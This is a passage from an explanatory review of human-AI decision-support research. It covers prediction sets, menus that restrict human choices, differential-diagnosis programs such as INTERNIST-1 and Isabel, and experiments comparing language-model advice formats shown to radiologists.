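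One argument for prediction sets is that reliable probabilities are hard to get. The data needed to make probabilities accurate for every label grows exponentially with the number of labels, while a conformal set can reach its average coverage even with a badly calibrated model. Even a reliable probability can mislead a physician who has noticed something that the model's data don't include. Hullman and colleagues accept both points, but they criticize researchers for proving a great deal about coverage without showing how it leads to good decisions.

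*Multi-Round Human-AI Collaboration with User-Specified Requirements* (Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues, 2026) replaces the single coverage rate with two rates that depend on what the person already thinks. The person answers first, and the system then limits how often its set leaves out a right answer the person had and how often it fails to offer one the person had missed. After each case, the system loosens or tightens its cutoffs to stay near both limits.

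They tested this with 50 online participants, who saw an image for one second and guessed how many shapes of a given kind it contained. Each guess was a range of three consecutive numbers, which participants could revise after seeing the AI's set and getting a second, shorter look at the image. With one version of the system, people abandoned a right guess in 35.3% of the rounds where the AI's set left it out, compared with 5.1% of the other rounds. With another version, people who had started with a wrong guess found the right answer in 35.8% of the rounds where the set contained it and in 6.4% of the rounds where it didn't.

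Some images were probably harder for both the person and the AI, so the sets may not have caused all of these differences. But Noorani and colleagues also assigned people to the versions at random, and people abandoned correct guesses more often with the version that was allowed to omit more correct answers. Sets can therefore lead people to abandon a correct answer, just as a single recommendation can.

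### Unequal benefits across groups

A prediction set that helps people on average may help them more with some kinds of case than with others. Cresswell, Kumar and colleagues (2024) studied this with 600 online participants in *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact*. The three tasks were identifying occupations from photographs, occupations from short biographies, and emotions from voice recordings. They grouped the photographs into four categories by the age of the person shown, and the biographies and recordings by whether the person was a man or a woman.

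Cresswell and colleagues expected that giving every group the same coverage, the usual recommendation for fairness, would backfire. When a model is less accurate on photographs of older people, it can reach equal coverage only by giving longer sets for them and shorter ones for everyone else, and people do worse with longer sets.

The researchers measured each group's benefit by how much the prediction sets multiplied its odds of a right answer, then divided the largest benefit by the smallest. A result of 1 means that all groups benefited equally.

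| Task | Standard sets | Sets with equal coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 1.26 | 1.51 |
| Biographies | 1.12 | 1.33 |
| Voices | 1.01 | 1.28 |

Equalizing coverage widened the gap in all three tasks. In the photograph task, when the person was older, the odds of a right answer with equal-coverage sets were 0.91 times the odds without an aid, but this could easily be due to chance. The measure exaggerates small gaps because it always divides the larger benefit by the smaller and so can't fall below 1. The agreement across the three tasks is stronger evidence than any single figure.

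Cresswell and colleagues recommend making the sets equally long for every group instead, but their own data give this mixed support. They tested a third kind of set whose average length in the biography task was almost identical for men and women, and the gap was still 1.34, as large as with equal coverage. Equal length also means that the harder group's sets will contain the right answer less often. *Beyond Procedure* (2026) continues this line of work, partly by using a language model in place of human participants.

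### Evidence from medicine

Experiments that give prediction sets to experts are hard to find, even among work from 2025 and 2026, so the 2024 results with online participants remain the main evidence on how sets affect decisions. *On the Limits of Selective AI Prediction* (2025) tested a related approach with 259 clinicians, who diagnosed the causes of patients' acute respiratory failure using an AI that hid its predictions for some conditions. Hiding an uncertain prediction is different from listing several possible answers, so this experiment can't settle whether sets help clinicians.

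Other medical studies examine the sets without testing what clinicians do with them. In *Probing, Fusion, and Trustworthiness* (2026), which covers several cancer classification tasks, the sets contained the right label in 79.7% of the cases where the model's top answer was wrong, so a clinician choosing from them could correct at most that share of the errors. *Validation of conformal prediction in cervical atypia classification* compared sets with the labels experts had given to images of cervical cells, sometimes several per image, and found an exact match only about a third of the time. A set can therefore meet its coverage target and still differ from the list of possibilities an expert would give.

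Clinicians could also use a prediction set to decide whether they need more evidence. For one breast cancer patient in *Probing, Fusion, and Trustworthiness*, the set didn't settle the tumor's level of HER2, a protein that some cancer drugs target. A clinician who saw this could order another lab test before choosing a treatment. Participants in the online experiments had to pick a label immediately, so their accuracy doesn't measure this benefit.

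## Menus that limit what the human may choose

In most of the prediction-set experiments, people could give an answer that wasn't on the menu. A designer can also require them to choose one of the options shown. Pilots already face similar restrictions. *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets* (Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez, 2023) points out that some automated aircraft systems stop the pilot from taking certain actions.

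If a menu contains the right answer, requiring people to choose from it can only help, because it rules out only wrong answers. If the right answer is missing, the requirement guarantees a mistake.

Suppose physicians use a menu to diagnose 100 patients, and it contains the right diagnosis for 95 of them. When the physicians are free to choose a diagnosis outside the menu, they do so for 12 of those 95 patients and are wrong each time. They also do so for three of the other five patients and are right about two. If they must choose from the menu, they lose these two correct diagnoses, but they gain six if they pick the right condition for half of the 12. More discerning physicians might leave the menu for only two of the 95 and find the right diagnosis for four of the other five. If they had to choose from the menu, they would lose four correct diagnoses and gain at most two.

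So the case for binding depends on people being bad at judging when to leave.

### Having to choose from the set

Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez tested menus that limit what people may choose with 2,751 online participants, who made 194,407 choices about 1,200 distorted photographs. Each photograph belonged to one of 16 categories, such as chair, truck or bear. People working alone were right 76.0% of the time, and the classifier that supplied the prediction sets was right 84.8% of the time.

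In the strict version, participants could choose only from the prediction set. In the lenient version, they could also select "Other" and then pick any of the remaining categories. If the set was empty, participants in both versions could choose from all 16 categories.

The strict version led to higher accuracy at every competitive coverage rate. At very low coverage rates, the two versions led to similar accuracy because many sets were empty and people were effectively working alone.

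To explain the result, Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez looked at the lenient version and found that people gave the right answer from outside the set less often than they gave a wrong answer when the set contained the right one. This fits the idea that people leave the menu at the wrong times, but doesn't establish it, because the second count also includes people who picked a wrong item from the set. Requiring people to choose from the set wouldn't prevent that error. Testing the idea directly would require counting how often people left a set that contained the right answer.

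The result may also depend on who is choosing. These participants were less accurate than the classifier, so their reasons for overruling it were probably often poor. A specialist who knows something the classifier doesn't would lose more from a binding menu. A binding menu makes little difference if people rarely choose outside it, as in the experiment by Cresswell and colleagues that compared prediction sets with lists of three.

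When people must choose from the menu, the choice of coverage rate matters more, because a menu that omits the right answer guarantees an error. But a higher rate makes menus longer, and people were less likely to pick the right answer from a longer menu, except on easy images. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez therefore searched for the rate at which people made the most correct choices.

The method assumes that a person who finds the right answer in a long set would also find it in a shorter set that still contains it, and that a person who misses it in a short set would also miss it in a longer one. Each response therefore gives information about many possible cutoffs. With 120 calibration cases there are 120 cutoffs to compare, and each round of comparison takes about seven responses instead of 120.

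### People who would have been right alone

A binding menu can raise average accuracy and still cause mistakes that people wouldn't have made without it. Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez (2024) call this counterfactual harm in *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets*.

| Patient | Physician alone | Right diagnosis on the menu? | Physician with the menu | Effect |
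|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Right | Yes | Right | None |
| 2 | Right | No | Wrong | Harm |
| 3 | Wrong | Yes | Right | Benefit |
| 4 | Wrong | No | Wrong | None |

The physician gets two of the four patients right with or without the menu, so comparing average accuracy would show no effect. But the restriction makes patient 2 worse off, so the rate of counterfactual harm is 25%.

This rate is difficult to measure because nobody can observe the same physician making the same decision for the first time both with and without the menu. Straitouri and colleagues therefore rely on the assumption behind the search method above, that removing wrong options never causes a person to miss the right one. The menu can then cause harm only as it did for patient 2, when the physician knew the answer and the menu left it out. A hospital could estimate the rate from past unaided diagnoses, without trying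 the menu on anyone.

Researchers can't check the assumption for individual decisions, and it could be false. The physician might have been right about patient 1 on her own, but choose wrongly after a short menu draws her attention to a plausible alternative. A weaker assumption is that, on average, people are at least as likely to find the right answer in a shorter menu that still contains it. Researchers can test this one, but it gives only a range for the harm.

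Suppose physicians working alone got 77 of 100 past cases right. The menu would have left out the right diagnosis in 3 of these 77 cases and in 4 of the 23 they got wrong, so the harm rate is at least 3%. The menu contains the right diagnosis in the other 93 cases, and physicians alone got 19 of those wrong. Under the weaker assumption, they would make at most 19 errors in those 93 cases with the menu. In the worst case, all 19 would be in cases they would have got right alone, which, added to the first 3, gives an upper limit of 22%. Straitouri and colleagues acknowledge that the gap between the two limits is often large.

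Under the stronger assumption, a designer can also cap the harm in advance. The method resembles the one for setting coverage, but counts only the calibration cases where the person was right alone and the menu omitted the answer. The designer then accepts a cutoff only if

(harmed cases + 1) ÷ (calibration cases + 1) ≤ the chosen limit

With a limit of 1% and 500 calibration cases, the menu may harm at most four of them. With fewer than 99 cases, only a menu with every option can meet the limit. Like a coverage rate, the limit holds on average over new cases from the same population.

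When Straitouri and colleagues applied this to the distorted photographs, every cutoff that let the system omit options caused some harm. The most accurate menus exceeded a harm limit of 1%, so staying within that limit meant giving up some accuracy. Their measure counts all errors equally, but for a physician, a menu that omits a torn aorta is much worse than one that omits a mild infection.

### Letting the person propose answers first

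If a person tells a system which answers she is considering, the system can be designed to remove them less readily. In *Human-AI Collaborative Uncertainty Quantification* (Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues, 2025), the person first lists the answers she considers possible. The system then removes some and adds others, using one cutoff for answers on her list and another for the rest.

In the earlier example of the man with chest pain, the aid assigned probabilities of 45% to a heart attack, 25% to a clot in the lung, 15% to a torn aorta and 7% to inflammation of the sac around the heart. Suppose the physician lists the torn aorta and the inflammation. If the system keeps any of her suggestions with a probability of at least 10% and adds any other diagnosis with a probability of at least 20%, the final set contains the heart attack, the clot and the torn aorta. A single cutoff of 20% would have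 removed the torn aorta, which was the correct diagnosis.

The two cutoffs enforce the same two limits as in the earlier shape-counting experiment. Unlike the harm rate above, the limit on removing right answers counts only cases where the person had listed the right answer. If the system removes it in 3 of the 77 cases where the physician had it, the rate is 3.9%, not 3%. Both limits apply to what the set contains, so the physician can still pick a wrong item from it.

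The calibration also assumes that people keep making lists as they did before. A physician who learns that the system reliably adds common conditions might stop listing them, so Noorani and colleagues also offer a version that keeps adjusting its cutoffs, as the shape-counting system did. For that later system, they let the user decide what counts as having had the answer, such as listing it in the latest round or in any round.

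### Restricting a series of actions

In some tasks, each decision changes the situation for the next. *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) studied binding menus in a game about fighting a forest fire. The forest is a grid of 100 tiles. At each step the player puts out the fire on one burning tile, and the fire then spreads at random to neighboring tiles, more easily where there are more trees. A tile burns out after three steps if the player doesn't put out the fire on it. The player's score is the number of healthy tiles left when the fire is over.

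The researchers trained an AI on 150,000 simulated games to estimate how well the rest of the game would go after watering each burning tile. The menu comes from these estimates in three steps:

1. Rescale the estimates so that the best tile gets 1 and the worst gets 0.
2. Add a small random boost to every tile except the best.
3. Allow the best tile and every tile whose boosted value is within a distance ε (epsilon) of it.

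If four tiles have values of 1, 0.93, 0.6 and 0, and the boost is negligible, an ε of 0.1 allows the first two and an ε of 0.5 allows the first three. At ε = 0 the player can usually choose only the AI's top choice, so the AI is effectively playing alone. At ε = 1 the player can choose any burning tile and plays without the AI's help. The random boost makes average results change smoothly with ε, which helps a search algorithm find a good ε in fewer games.

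The 1,600 online participants played 16,000 games with different values of ε. They did best with ε at around 0.1, where the menu removed the tiles the AI considered clearly worse but often left a choice. At that value, their average reward was 29.65% higher than that of people playing alone and 2.31% higher than the AI's. The reward is minus the number of tiles that catch fire, so a 2.31% gain would save about one tile in a game where the AI lost 40.

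Even so, beating the AI is notable because people who could overrule a more accurate AI usually made its decisions worse in the experiments pooled by Vaccaro and colleagues. The AI here was much better at the game than people playing alone, yet people choosing from a limited menu still improved on its results. If the designer finds the right ε and the task doesn't change afterward, the menu also can't do worse on average than either the person or the AI alone, because the extreme values of ε leave the decision entirely to one or the other.

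The researchers identified the best values of ε in the same games they used to measure the gain, which tends to overstate the gain. No group saw the AI's preferred tiles highlighted but could choose any tile, so the experiment shows that a binding menu can work, but not that it works better than the same menu offered as advice. The AI had also practiced this game many thousands of times, so success in it does not show that the method would work for a real fire crew.

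### How people experience the restriction

In *Give Me a Choice*, Faas, Bergs and colleagues (2024) examined how binding menus affect people's sense of control. Their 274 participants oversaw a simulated delivery drone in ten 40-second videos. Near the end of each video, the drone ran into trouble, such as strong wind or a failing battery, and the participant had up to seven seconds to choose what it should do. The screen always displayed six actions, such as flying higher or landing immediately. Depending on the group, participants could select one, two, four or all six, and any others were grayed out.

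In each of the first nine videos, only one action saved the drone, and people could always select it. In the tenth, the drone crashed whatever they chose.

Participants with one selectable action were more accurate and faster than each of the other groups. They also found the task less demanding than participants with four or six actions did. Accuracy did not differ significantly among the groups with two, four and six actions, though it tended to fall as the number of actions rose.

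But participants with one action felt less autonomous than the other groups, and found the work less meaningful than participants with two or six actions did. The table shows how much higher the other groups' ratings were on a seven-point scale, calculated from the statistical model Faas and colleagues report.

| Rating and group | After video 1 | After video 5 | After video 9 | After video 10 (crash) |
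|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy, two actions | 0.31 | 0.99 | 0.64 | 0.51 |
| Autonomy, four actions | 0.23 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.94 |
| Autonomy, six actions | 0.45 | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| Meaningfulness, two actions | 0.12 | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.63 |
| Meaningfulness, four actions | 0.00 | 0.29 | 0.55 | 0.69 |
| Meaningfulness, six actions | 0.31 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.85 |

The gaps generally grew over time, but not steadily. Most of the autonomy gap had appeared by the fifth video, while the gap in meaningfulness kept growing. The last column is harder to interpret, because participants with one action had just taken the only action the system allowed and watched the drone crash. The number of actions did not significantly affect how much fun participants had, but they had used the system for only about ten minutes.

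Among people who had a choice, those who felt more autonomous also made more correct decisions. Feeling autonomous may have helped them decide well, but the feeling may also have come from their success, since they learned the result after every decision.

Having just two selectable actions instead of one made people feel clearly more autonomous. Faas and colleagues see a risk that a designer could preserve this feeling of control by offering choices that hardly matter. For example, a second option that is never right would not help a person correct the system.

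The AI's perfect record in the first nine videos limits what the accuracy results can show. Participants with one selectable action only had to click it in time, so their accuracy mostly reflected the AI's. If the AI had been right 80% of the time, they could not have saved more than 80% of the drones, and people with more options might have done better. The experiment can't show how low the AI's accuracy would have to be for that to happen, or whether people would notice that the only permitted action was wrong. The tenth video doesn't help, because no action could have saved the drone.

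## Programs that list possible diagnoses

Differential-diagnosis generators, which researchers have built since the 1960s, are the option menus that physicians have used longest. These programs take a patient's symptoms, signs and test results and return a list of conditions that could explain them. The physician can still make a diagnosis that isn't on the list.

### From findings to a ranked list

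INTERNIST-1, a program developed at the University of Pittsburgh in the 1970s, is a well-documented example. Its successor, Quick Medical Reference (QMR), kept its collection of disease descriptions but ran on smaller computers. Miller, Pople and Myers (1982), in *INTERNIST-1, An Experimental Computer-Based Diagnostic Consultant for General Internal Medicine*, describe three ratings behind the list:

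- evoking strength, from 0 to 5: how strongly a finding suggests a particular disease
- frequency, from 1 to 5: how often patients with the disease have the finding
- import, from 1 to 5: how much the finding needs an explanation in any patient

*The background of INTERNIST I and QMR* lists an import rating of 5 for a hugely enlarged spleen and 1 for a poor appetite. The program converts the ratings into points for each disease.

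| Rating | Finding fits the disease (evoking strength) | Expected finding is absent (frequency) | Disease doesn't explain the finding (import) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +1 | | |
| 1 | +4 | −1 | −2 |
| 2 | +10 | −4 | −6 |
| 3 | +20 | −7 | −10 |
| 4 | +40 | −15 | −20 |
| 5 | +80 | −30 | −40 |

Suppose a patient has jaundice, has recently been drinking and is tender in the upper right of his abdomen. These findings add 4, 10 and 10 points to the score for alcoholic hepatitis, an inflammation of the liver. Most patients with the disease have a fever and he doesn't, so the program subtracts 15. He also has a cough that the disease doesn't explain. If the cough's import is 2, the program subtracts another 6 points, which leaves a total of 3. A biopsy could change the score a lot, because the program adds 20 points if the liver shows a particular pattern of white blood cells and subtracts 30 if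 it doesn't.

The program scores every disease that could explain at least one finding, sorts the diseases by score and sets aside those far below the top-scoring one. It then checks which of the rest compete with the top-scoring disease. Two diseases count as competitors if together they explain no more of the findings than one of them does alone. If they explain more together, the patient might have both.

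The ratings are expert judgments, because the medical literature rarely gives exact frequencies. Miller (2010), in *A History of the INTERNIST-1 and Quick Medical Reference (QMR) Computer-Assisted Diagnosis*, recalls that describing one disease usually meant reading 50 to 250 articles over two to four weeks. The whole collection took about 50 person-years.

The program Iliad produced its list by estimating a probability for each disease. Isabel compares the physician's own words with written descriptions of diseases, which makes entering a case much faster. *Diagnostic omission errors in acute paediatric practice* (Ramnarayan, Winrow and colleagues, 2006) describes a version of Isabel that displayed up to 30 suggestions, ten at a time, arranged by body system.

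### Why a list and not one answer

Designers of these programs wanted to counter premature closure, which is settling on a diagnosis too soon, much as some airline pilots settled on a route before comparing the alternatives properly. *Early diagnostic suggestions improve accuracy of GPs* (Kostopoulou, Rosen and colleagues, 2014) explains that physicians think of a few possible diagnoses within seconds of meeting a patient, and that these determine what they ask and how they interpret the answers. A list can bring up a condition before the physician stops looking. Isabel Healthcare still describes this as the purpose of its program, Isabel, and writes in its *Isabel DDx FAQs* that the program doesn't give the physician the diagnosis and is "just designed to help broaden the differential".

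These programs also had a practical reason to list several diagnoses, because a single recommendation would usually have been wrong. In *The Effectiveness of Electronic Differential Diagnoses (DDX) Generators* (2016), Riches, Panagioti and colleagues reviewed 36 articles on 11 programs. The lists included the right diagnosis in 70% of cases on average, though the figure ranged from 25% to 98% between studies. Only two studies reported how often the right diagnosis came first, and the figures were 23% and 28% of cases.

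The 70% figure is the share of cases in which the correct diagnosis appeared in the program's list, and those lists varied greatly in length. QMR averaged 48.5 diagnoses per case in one study, while Isabel averaged 13 in one study and 30 in another. Experts who judged the output of four programs considered only 21% to 46% of the listed diagnoses appropriate. Physicians therefore had to find the right condition among many that didn't fit.

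### Diagnoses gained and lost

*Enhancement of clinicians' diagnostic reasoning by computer-based consultation* (Friedman, Elstein and Wolf, 1999) reports one of the largest trials of the older programs. The trial had 216 participants, with equal numbers of faculty physicians, senior residents and fourth-year medical students. Each worked through nine difficult cases, first alone and then with either Iliad or QMR, and listed possible diagnoses both times.

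The right diagnosis was on participants' lists in 39.5% of cases before they used the program and 45.4% afterward, a net gain of 115 cases. Participants added a right diagnosis they had missed in 232 cases, but dropped one they had already listed in 117. Kostopoulou and colleagues mention that participants could list at most six diagnoses, so a new suggestion may sometimes have pushed out the right answer. Some changes in both directions might also have happened anyway, since no control group looked at the cases a second time without the program.

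A later experiment with Isabel had a better balance of gains and losses. In *Assessment of the potential impact of a reminder system* (2006), Ramnarayan, Roberts and colleagues had 76 participants work through a total of 751 case episodes. After using Isabel, participants added at least one important diagnosis in 12.5% of episodes and dropped no important ones. But they also removed important tests from their plans in 44 episodes (about 6%), which a study that scored only diagnoses would have missed.

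Riches and colleagues pooled five before-and-after studies, including Friedman's, and found a small average improvement of 0.15 standard deviations. They doubted that this improvement mattered much for patients. In two of the studies they reviewed, clinicians ignored a correct diagnosis that the program had listed. Only three of the 36 articles covered programs that clinicians used in real time, and many studies had a high risk of bias.

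### A list before or after the physician's own diagnosis

In the usual design, a physician examines the patient and enters the findings before getting the list of possible diagnoses. Kostopoulou and colleagues suspected that the list came too late. They had 297 British general practitioners diagnose nine simulated patients with chest pain, abdominal pain or breathlessness. In each case, an illness more common than the correct diagnosis could explain some of the symptoms.

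All the doctors read a short description of the patient and could then ask for more information. One group never saw a list of possible diagnoses. Another saw one before asking any questions, and the list stayed on the screen for at least 20 seconds. A third group gave a diagnosis first and then saw the conditions that their questions had not ruled out. The diagnoses were listed in random order so that doctors wouldn't neglect those at the bottom.

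Doctors without a list were right 63% of the time. Those with an early list were right 69% of the time, a statistically significant improvement, and they didn't ask for more information or take longer. Those with a late list were right 65% of the time, an improvement that could be due to chance. The four-point gap between the early and late lists could also be due to chance, so the evidence that an early list works better is only suggestive.

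The early lists averaged 17 conditions and always included the right one, yet doctors still chose the wrong diagnosis 31% of the time. The experiment did not test early lists that omit the right answer, which might do the most harm by narrowing the questions a doctor asks.

In *Diagnostic accuracy of GPs when using an early-intervention decision support system*, Kostopoulou, Porat and colleagues (2017) built the early list into a medical record system, where it appeared as soon as the doctor entered the reason for the visit. In consultations with actors playing patients, 34 general practitioners diagnosed correctly 49.5% of the time without the list and 58.3% with it. Consultations didn't get significantly longer, and the doctors didn't order significantly more tests. The doctors always used the program in their second session, but their accuracy didn't improve detectably within either session,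 so practice probably doesn't explain the gain. The lists may have been better than a real program's, because general practitioners had helped write them for these patients.

Sibbald, Monteiro and colleagues (2021) reached a different conclusion about timing in *Should electronic differential diagnosis support be used early or late*. They randomly assigned 190 students, residents and practicing physicians to use Isabel at one of two points in 16 written cases. The early group used it when they knew only the patient's age, sex and main complaint, and the late group used it after reading the whole case. The table shows how often the participants' own lists included the right diagnosis.

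| Point in the case | Isabel early | Isabel late |
|---|---|---|
| Main complaint only, before Isabel | 12% | 11% |
| Main complaint only, after Isabel | 19% | |
| Whole case | 25% | 21% (before Isabel) |
| Whole case, after Isabel | | 30% |

Early use of the program added 2.3 diagnoses to the average list and late use added 0.9, but the late group finished with the right diagnosis more often. The trial's registration, ISRCTN's *Reducing errors made by clinicians when making a diagnosis*, had predicted larger improvements from early use.

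The late group's 21% is a useful baseline because they had read the whole case without Isabel. Early users reached 25% at the same point, so seeing Isabel's list early may have helped a little. Part of the late group's rise to 30% may have come from looking at the case again. Sibbald and colleagues acknowledge that no group revised its diagnoses without the program.

The two teams also scored different tasks. Kostopoulou's doctors had to name one diagnosis, so a late list could help only if they gave up the answer they had just entered. Sibbald's participants could add any number of conditions without removing others, and a list counted as correct if it contained the right diagnosis, so adding a plausible condition could raise their score but not lower it. A late list may therefore be better at reminding physicians of a condition than at changing the diagnosis they act on.

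### Harada's lists of ten

In *Efficacy of Artificial-Intelligence-Driven Differential-Diagnosis List on the Diagnostic Accuracy of Physicians*, Harada, Katsukura and colleagues (2021) deliberately included many lists without the right answer, which none of the experiments above did. They recruited 22 physicians at a Japanese university hospital: five interns, eight residents and nine attending physicians (who had finished their specialist training).

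Each physician read 16 short case histories that an AI system had written from answers entered by real patients. They had two minutes per case to write down up to three diagnoses, with the most likely first. Eleven of them also saw the AI's ten most likely diagnoses. The researchers chose the cases so that this list contained the right diagnosis in eight and omitted it in the other eight. When the list contained the right diagnosis, it ranked it first in four cases and between fourth and ninth in the other four, so a single recommendation from the same AI would have been right in four of the 16 cases.

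An answer counted as correct if any of the physician's three diagnoses was right.

| Cases | With the list | Without the list |
|---|---|---|
| List contained the right diagnosis | 84.1% | 72.7% |
| List omitted it | 30.7% | 38.6% |
| All 16 | 57.4% | 56.3% |

None of these differences is statistically significant, and with 11 physicians per group the experiment could have missed fairly large effects. The pattern is still what one would expect if lists helped physicians when they included the correct diagnosis and misled them when they omitted it. If the rates in the table are accurate, physicians would do equally well with or without the list when about 41% of lists included the correct diagnosis. At the 70% average that Riches and colleagues found, physicians with the list would be right 68% of the time and those without it 62%. Harada's overall result may look worse than those of the other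 trials mainly because half of the lists omitted the correct diagnosis.

The physicians with lists left out the right diagnosis in 14 of the 88 answers where the list contained it (15.9%). Unlike the omission errors described earlier, these are cases of underreliance on the AI.

A physician made a commission error when every diagnosis they wrote was a wrong one from the AI's list. This happened in 26 of 176 answers (14.8%). Among the 88 answers where the list lacked the right diagnosis, the rate was at most 30%, which assumes all 26 errors occurred there. Interns made these errors in 25% of their answers and attending physicians in 9.4%, but only three interns saw the lists.

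In a second paper on the same experiment, *Effects of a Differential Diagnosis List of Artificial Intelligence on Differential Diagnoses*, Harada, Katsukura and colleagues (2021) checked all 975 diagnoses that the two groups wrote against the AI's lists. The lists included 70.2% of the diagnoses from physicians who saw them and 55.1% of those from physicians who didn't. Seeing the list therefore seems to have reduced the share of diagnoses outside it by about a third.

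The effect was 10 percentage points for the diagnosis physicians considered most likely and about 18 for the second and third on their lists. The physicians may therefore have used the AI's suggestions partly to fill the remaining spaces. A study that asked for only one diagnosis would probably have found a smaller effect.

When the list omitted the right answer, 56.1% of the diagnoses from physicians who saw it were on the list, compared with 39.9% from physicians who didn't see it. Matches were about 30 points more common when the list contained the right answer, which Harada and colleagues take as a sign that physicians could partly recognize a bad list. But the gap was just as large among physicians who never saw the lists, so it is poor evidence of that. Their view gets some support from another comparison: seeing the list reduced the share of diagnoses that were not on it by 45% when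 it contained the right answer, but by only 27% when it didn't.

Most residents and attending physicians said they thought of their own diagnoses before checking the list, while most interns checked it soon after reading the case. The interns' diagnoses also shifted the most toward the list, from 52.5% to 79.3%. The order may have contributed to this shift, but interns also knew less medicine, and the experiment didn't assign anyone to read the list first. Recording one's own answer first needs to be tested in separate experiments.

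*Incidence of Diagnostic Errors Among Unexpectedly Hospitalized Patients* followed up the history-taking system in ordinary practice, covering 146 outpatients who were unexpectedly hospitalized within two weeks. Diagnostic errors had occurred in 11% of cases (about 16), with no significant link to the list's accuracy. Because there were so few errors and no comparison group without the system, the study provides little evidence on whether the lists helped.

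### The missing comparison

None of these trials compared a list with a single diagnosis from the same program. Friedman's participants served as their own comparison, Kostopoulou and Harada compared lists with no list, and Sibbald compared using a list at two different times. The improvements are therefore evidence that a list can be better than no list, but they don't show whether it is better than a single recommendation.

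The trials also didn't randomly vary the number of diagnoses shown. Kostopoulou's lists of about 17 improved accuracy and Harada's lists of ten did not, but Kostopoulou's always included the right diagnosis and Harada's included it half the time, so the results don't show that longer lists are better. A fair test would use one program's top diagnosis, top five and top 20 on the same patients, and score the final diagnosis.

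### Why physicians rarely used them

An accurate program was of little use if nobody opened it, and some programs took a long time to use. Riches and colleagues found that entering a case took 22 minutes in Meditel, another early program, 30 minutes in DXplain and up to four hours in QMR. Isabel cut this to six minutes at most, and sometimes to less than a minute. In Sibbald's experiment, people spent an average of 89 seconds with Isabel when they used it early and 189 seconds when they used it late.

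Physicians seem to have found even a few minutes too long, or else they didn't think they needed help. Kostopoulou and colleagues cite a trial in which junior doctors in children's clinics looked at Isabel's advice only about 2% of the time. With an automatic list, like the one Kostopoulou's group built into the medical record, doctors don't have to notice that they need advice. They did have to record symptoms during the visit to keep the list up to date, and they entered about 12 items per patient instead of fewer than two, but those entries also went into the patient's record.

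Six of the 11 programs in the 2016 review were already off the market. Isabel remained available, and researchers still test it, with mixed results. Riches and colleagues calculated an average coverage of 89% from earlier studies. In *Evaluation of medical decision support systems (DDX generators) using real medical cases*, however, Isabel and a competitor identified the experts' diagnosis in only about half of the cases. *Cracking the code*, which compared Isabel with teams of specialists on rare diseases, concluded that Isabel may not yet be fully effective on its own.

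Language models have largely replaced these programs. They can work from ordinary notes or a conversation, without a special vocabulary of findings, which removes most of the work of entering a case. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, for example, the AI helped during a spoken consultation. A model can also give either a list or a single diagnosis from the same information.

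## Language-model advice to physicians in different formats

A language model can present its advice on the same patient as a single diagnosis, a list or a written argument. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, tested all three formats on 101 American radiologists. Some saw a single diagnosis and others saw a list, which allows a comparison that the trials of older diagnosis programs lacked.

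### Four groups of radiologists

Each radiologist diagnosed the same 20 patients from a short description and one or two CT or MRI images. The cases came from a quiz in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, but the radiologists had to type a diagnosis instead of choosing one from the quiz's options. One group worked without AI. The other three saw advice from GPT-4, an OpenAI model, in one of these formats:

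- one diagnosis, with little or no explanation
- the five likeliest diagnoses in order, each with a short justification
- one diagnosis with the step-by-step reasoning that led to it

Spitzer and colleagues left the model's mistakes in the advice they showed radiologists. The last two rows of the table show how often radiologists gave the model's diagnosis as their own. For the list, the model's diagnosis means the first item. The figures are ranges because the researchers reported results separately for good and faulty explanations.

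| | One diagnosis | Five diagnoses | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists in the group | 24 | 30 | 23 |
| Model's accuracy | 75% | 65% (first item), 80% (any item) | 80% |
| Radiologists' gain over no aid, in points | 5.0 | 2.5 | 12.2 |
| Uncertainty range of the gain | −1.8 to 11.8 | −4.0 to 9.0 | 5.3 to 19.2 |
| Gave the model's diagnosis when it was right | 81–90% | 75–88% | 91–94% |
| Gave the model's diagnosis when it was wrong | 25–31% | 63–80% | 30% |

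Only the gain with reasoning was statistically significant. Radiologists who saw reasoning also did better than those who saw one diagnosis (by 7.2 points) or five (by 9.7 points). The model alone was more accurate than any group of radiologists.

The list did 2.5 points worse than the single diagnosis. With groups of this size, the true difference could be anywhere from about nine points worse to four points better, so the experiment doesn't show which is better.

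### Following a wrong first item

The last row of the table looks like strong evidence against lists. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that five named diagnoses can make a physician feel that nothing is missing. They cite a 1978 study by Baruch Fischhoff and colleagues on how people judge whether a diagram of possible causes is complete. This explanation also fits the image-labeling experiment described earlier, in which ten wrong labels misled people more than one wrong label did.

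The three groups saw different mistakes because Spitzer and colleagues used a separate prompt for each format, which changed the model's answers as well as their presentation. The model misdiagnosed five patients when it gave one diagnosis and four when it reasoned step by step. When it gave a list, the first diagnosis was wrong for seven patients, but the second was right for three of them.

It isn't obvious which of these seven patients the 63–80% covers. The adherence figures for the list group work out to whole numbers of answers only if 16 lists count as right and four as wrong. This suggests the high rates come from the four lists that didn't contain the right diagnosis. If so, the rates don't show that radiologists overlooked a right answer listed second.

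Four lists are a very small sample. Thirty radiologists give 120 answers about them, but one especially convincing mistake could account for a quarter of those answers. For example, a rare tumor that looks exactly like a common one might fool nearly everyone, whatever the AI suggests.

The rates also need an unaided baseline, like the one in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*. The radiologists without AI typed diagnoses for the same 20 patients, so researchers could count how often they happened to give each wrong first item. Spitzer and colleagues have made their data public, so others could do the count too.

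The last three diagnoses in each list were also never correct. The right diagnosis came first in 13 lists and second in three. A list of two would have included it just as often, 80% of the time, with three fewer wrong diagnoses to consider.

### Patients for whom all formats gave equally good advice

Part of the advantage of reasoning could come from better answers, since the model was right for 80% of patients with reasoning and 75% without it. Spitzer and colleagues checked this in two ways and got different results.

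The advantage of reasoning remained after statistical adjustment for whether the model's diagnosis and explanation were correct. The odds of a right answer were about 1.7 times as high with reasoning as with a single diagnosis, and 2.8 times as high as with a list of diagnoses.

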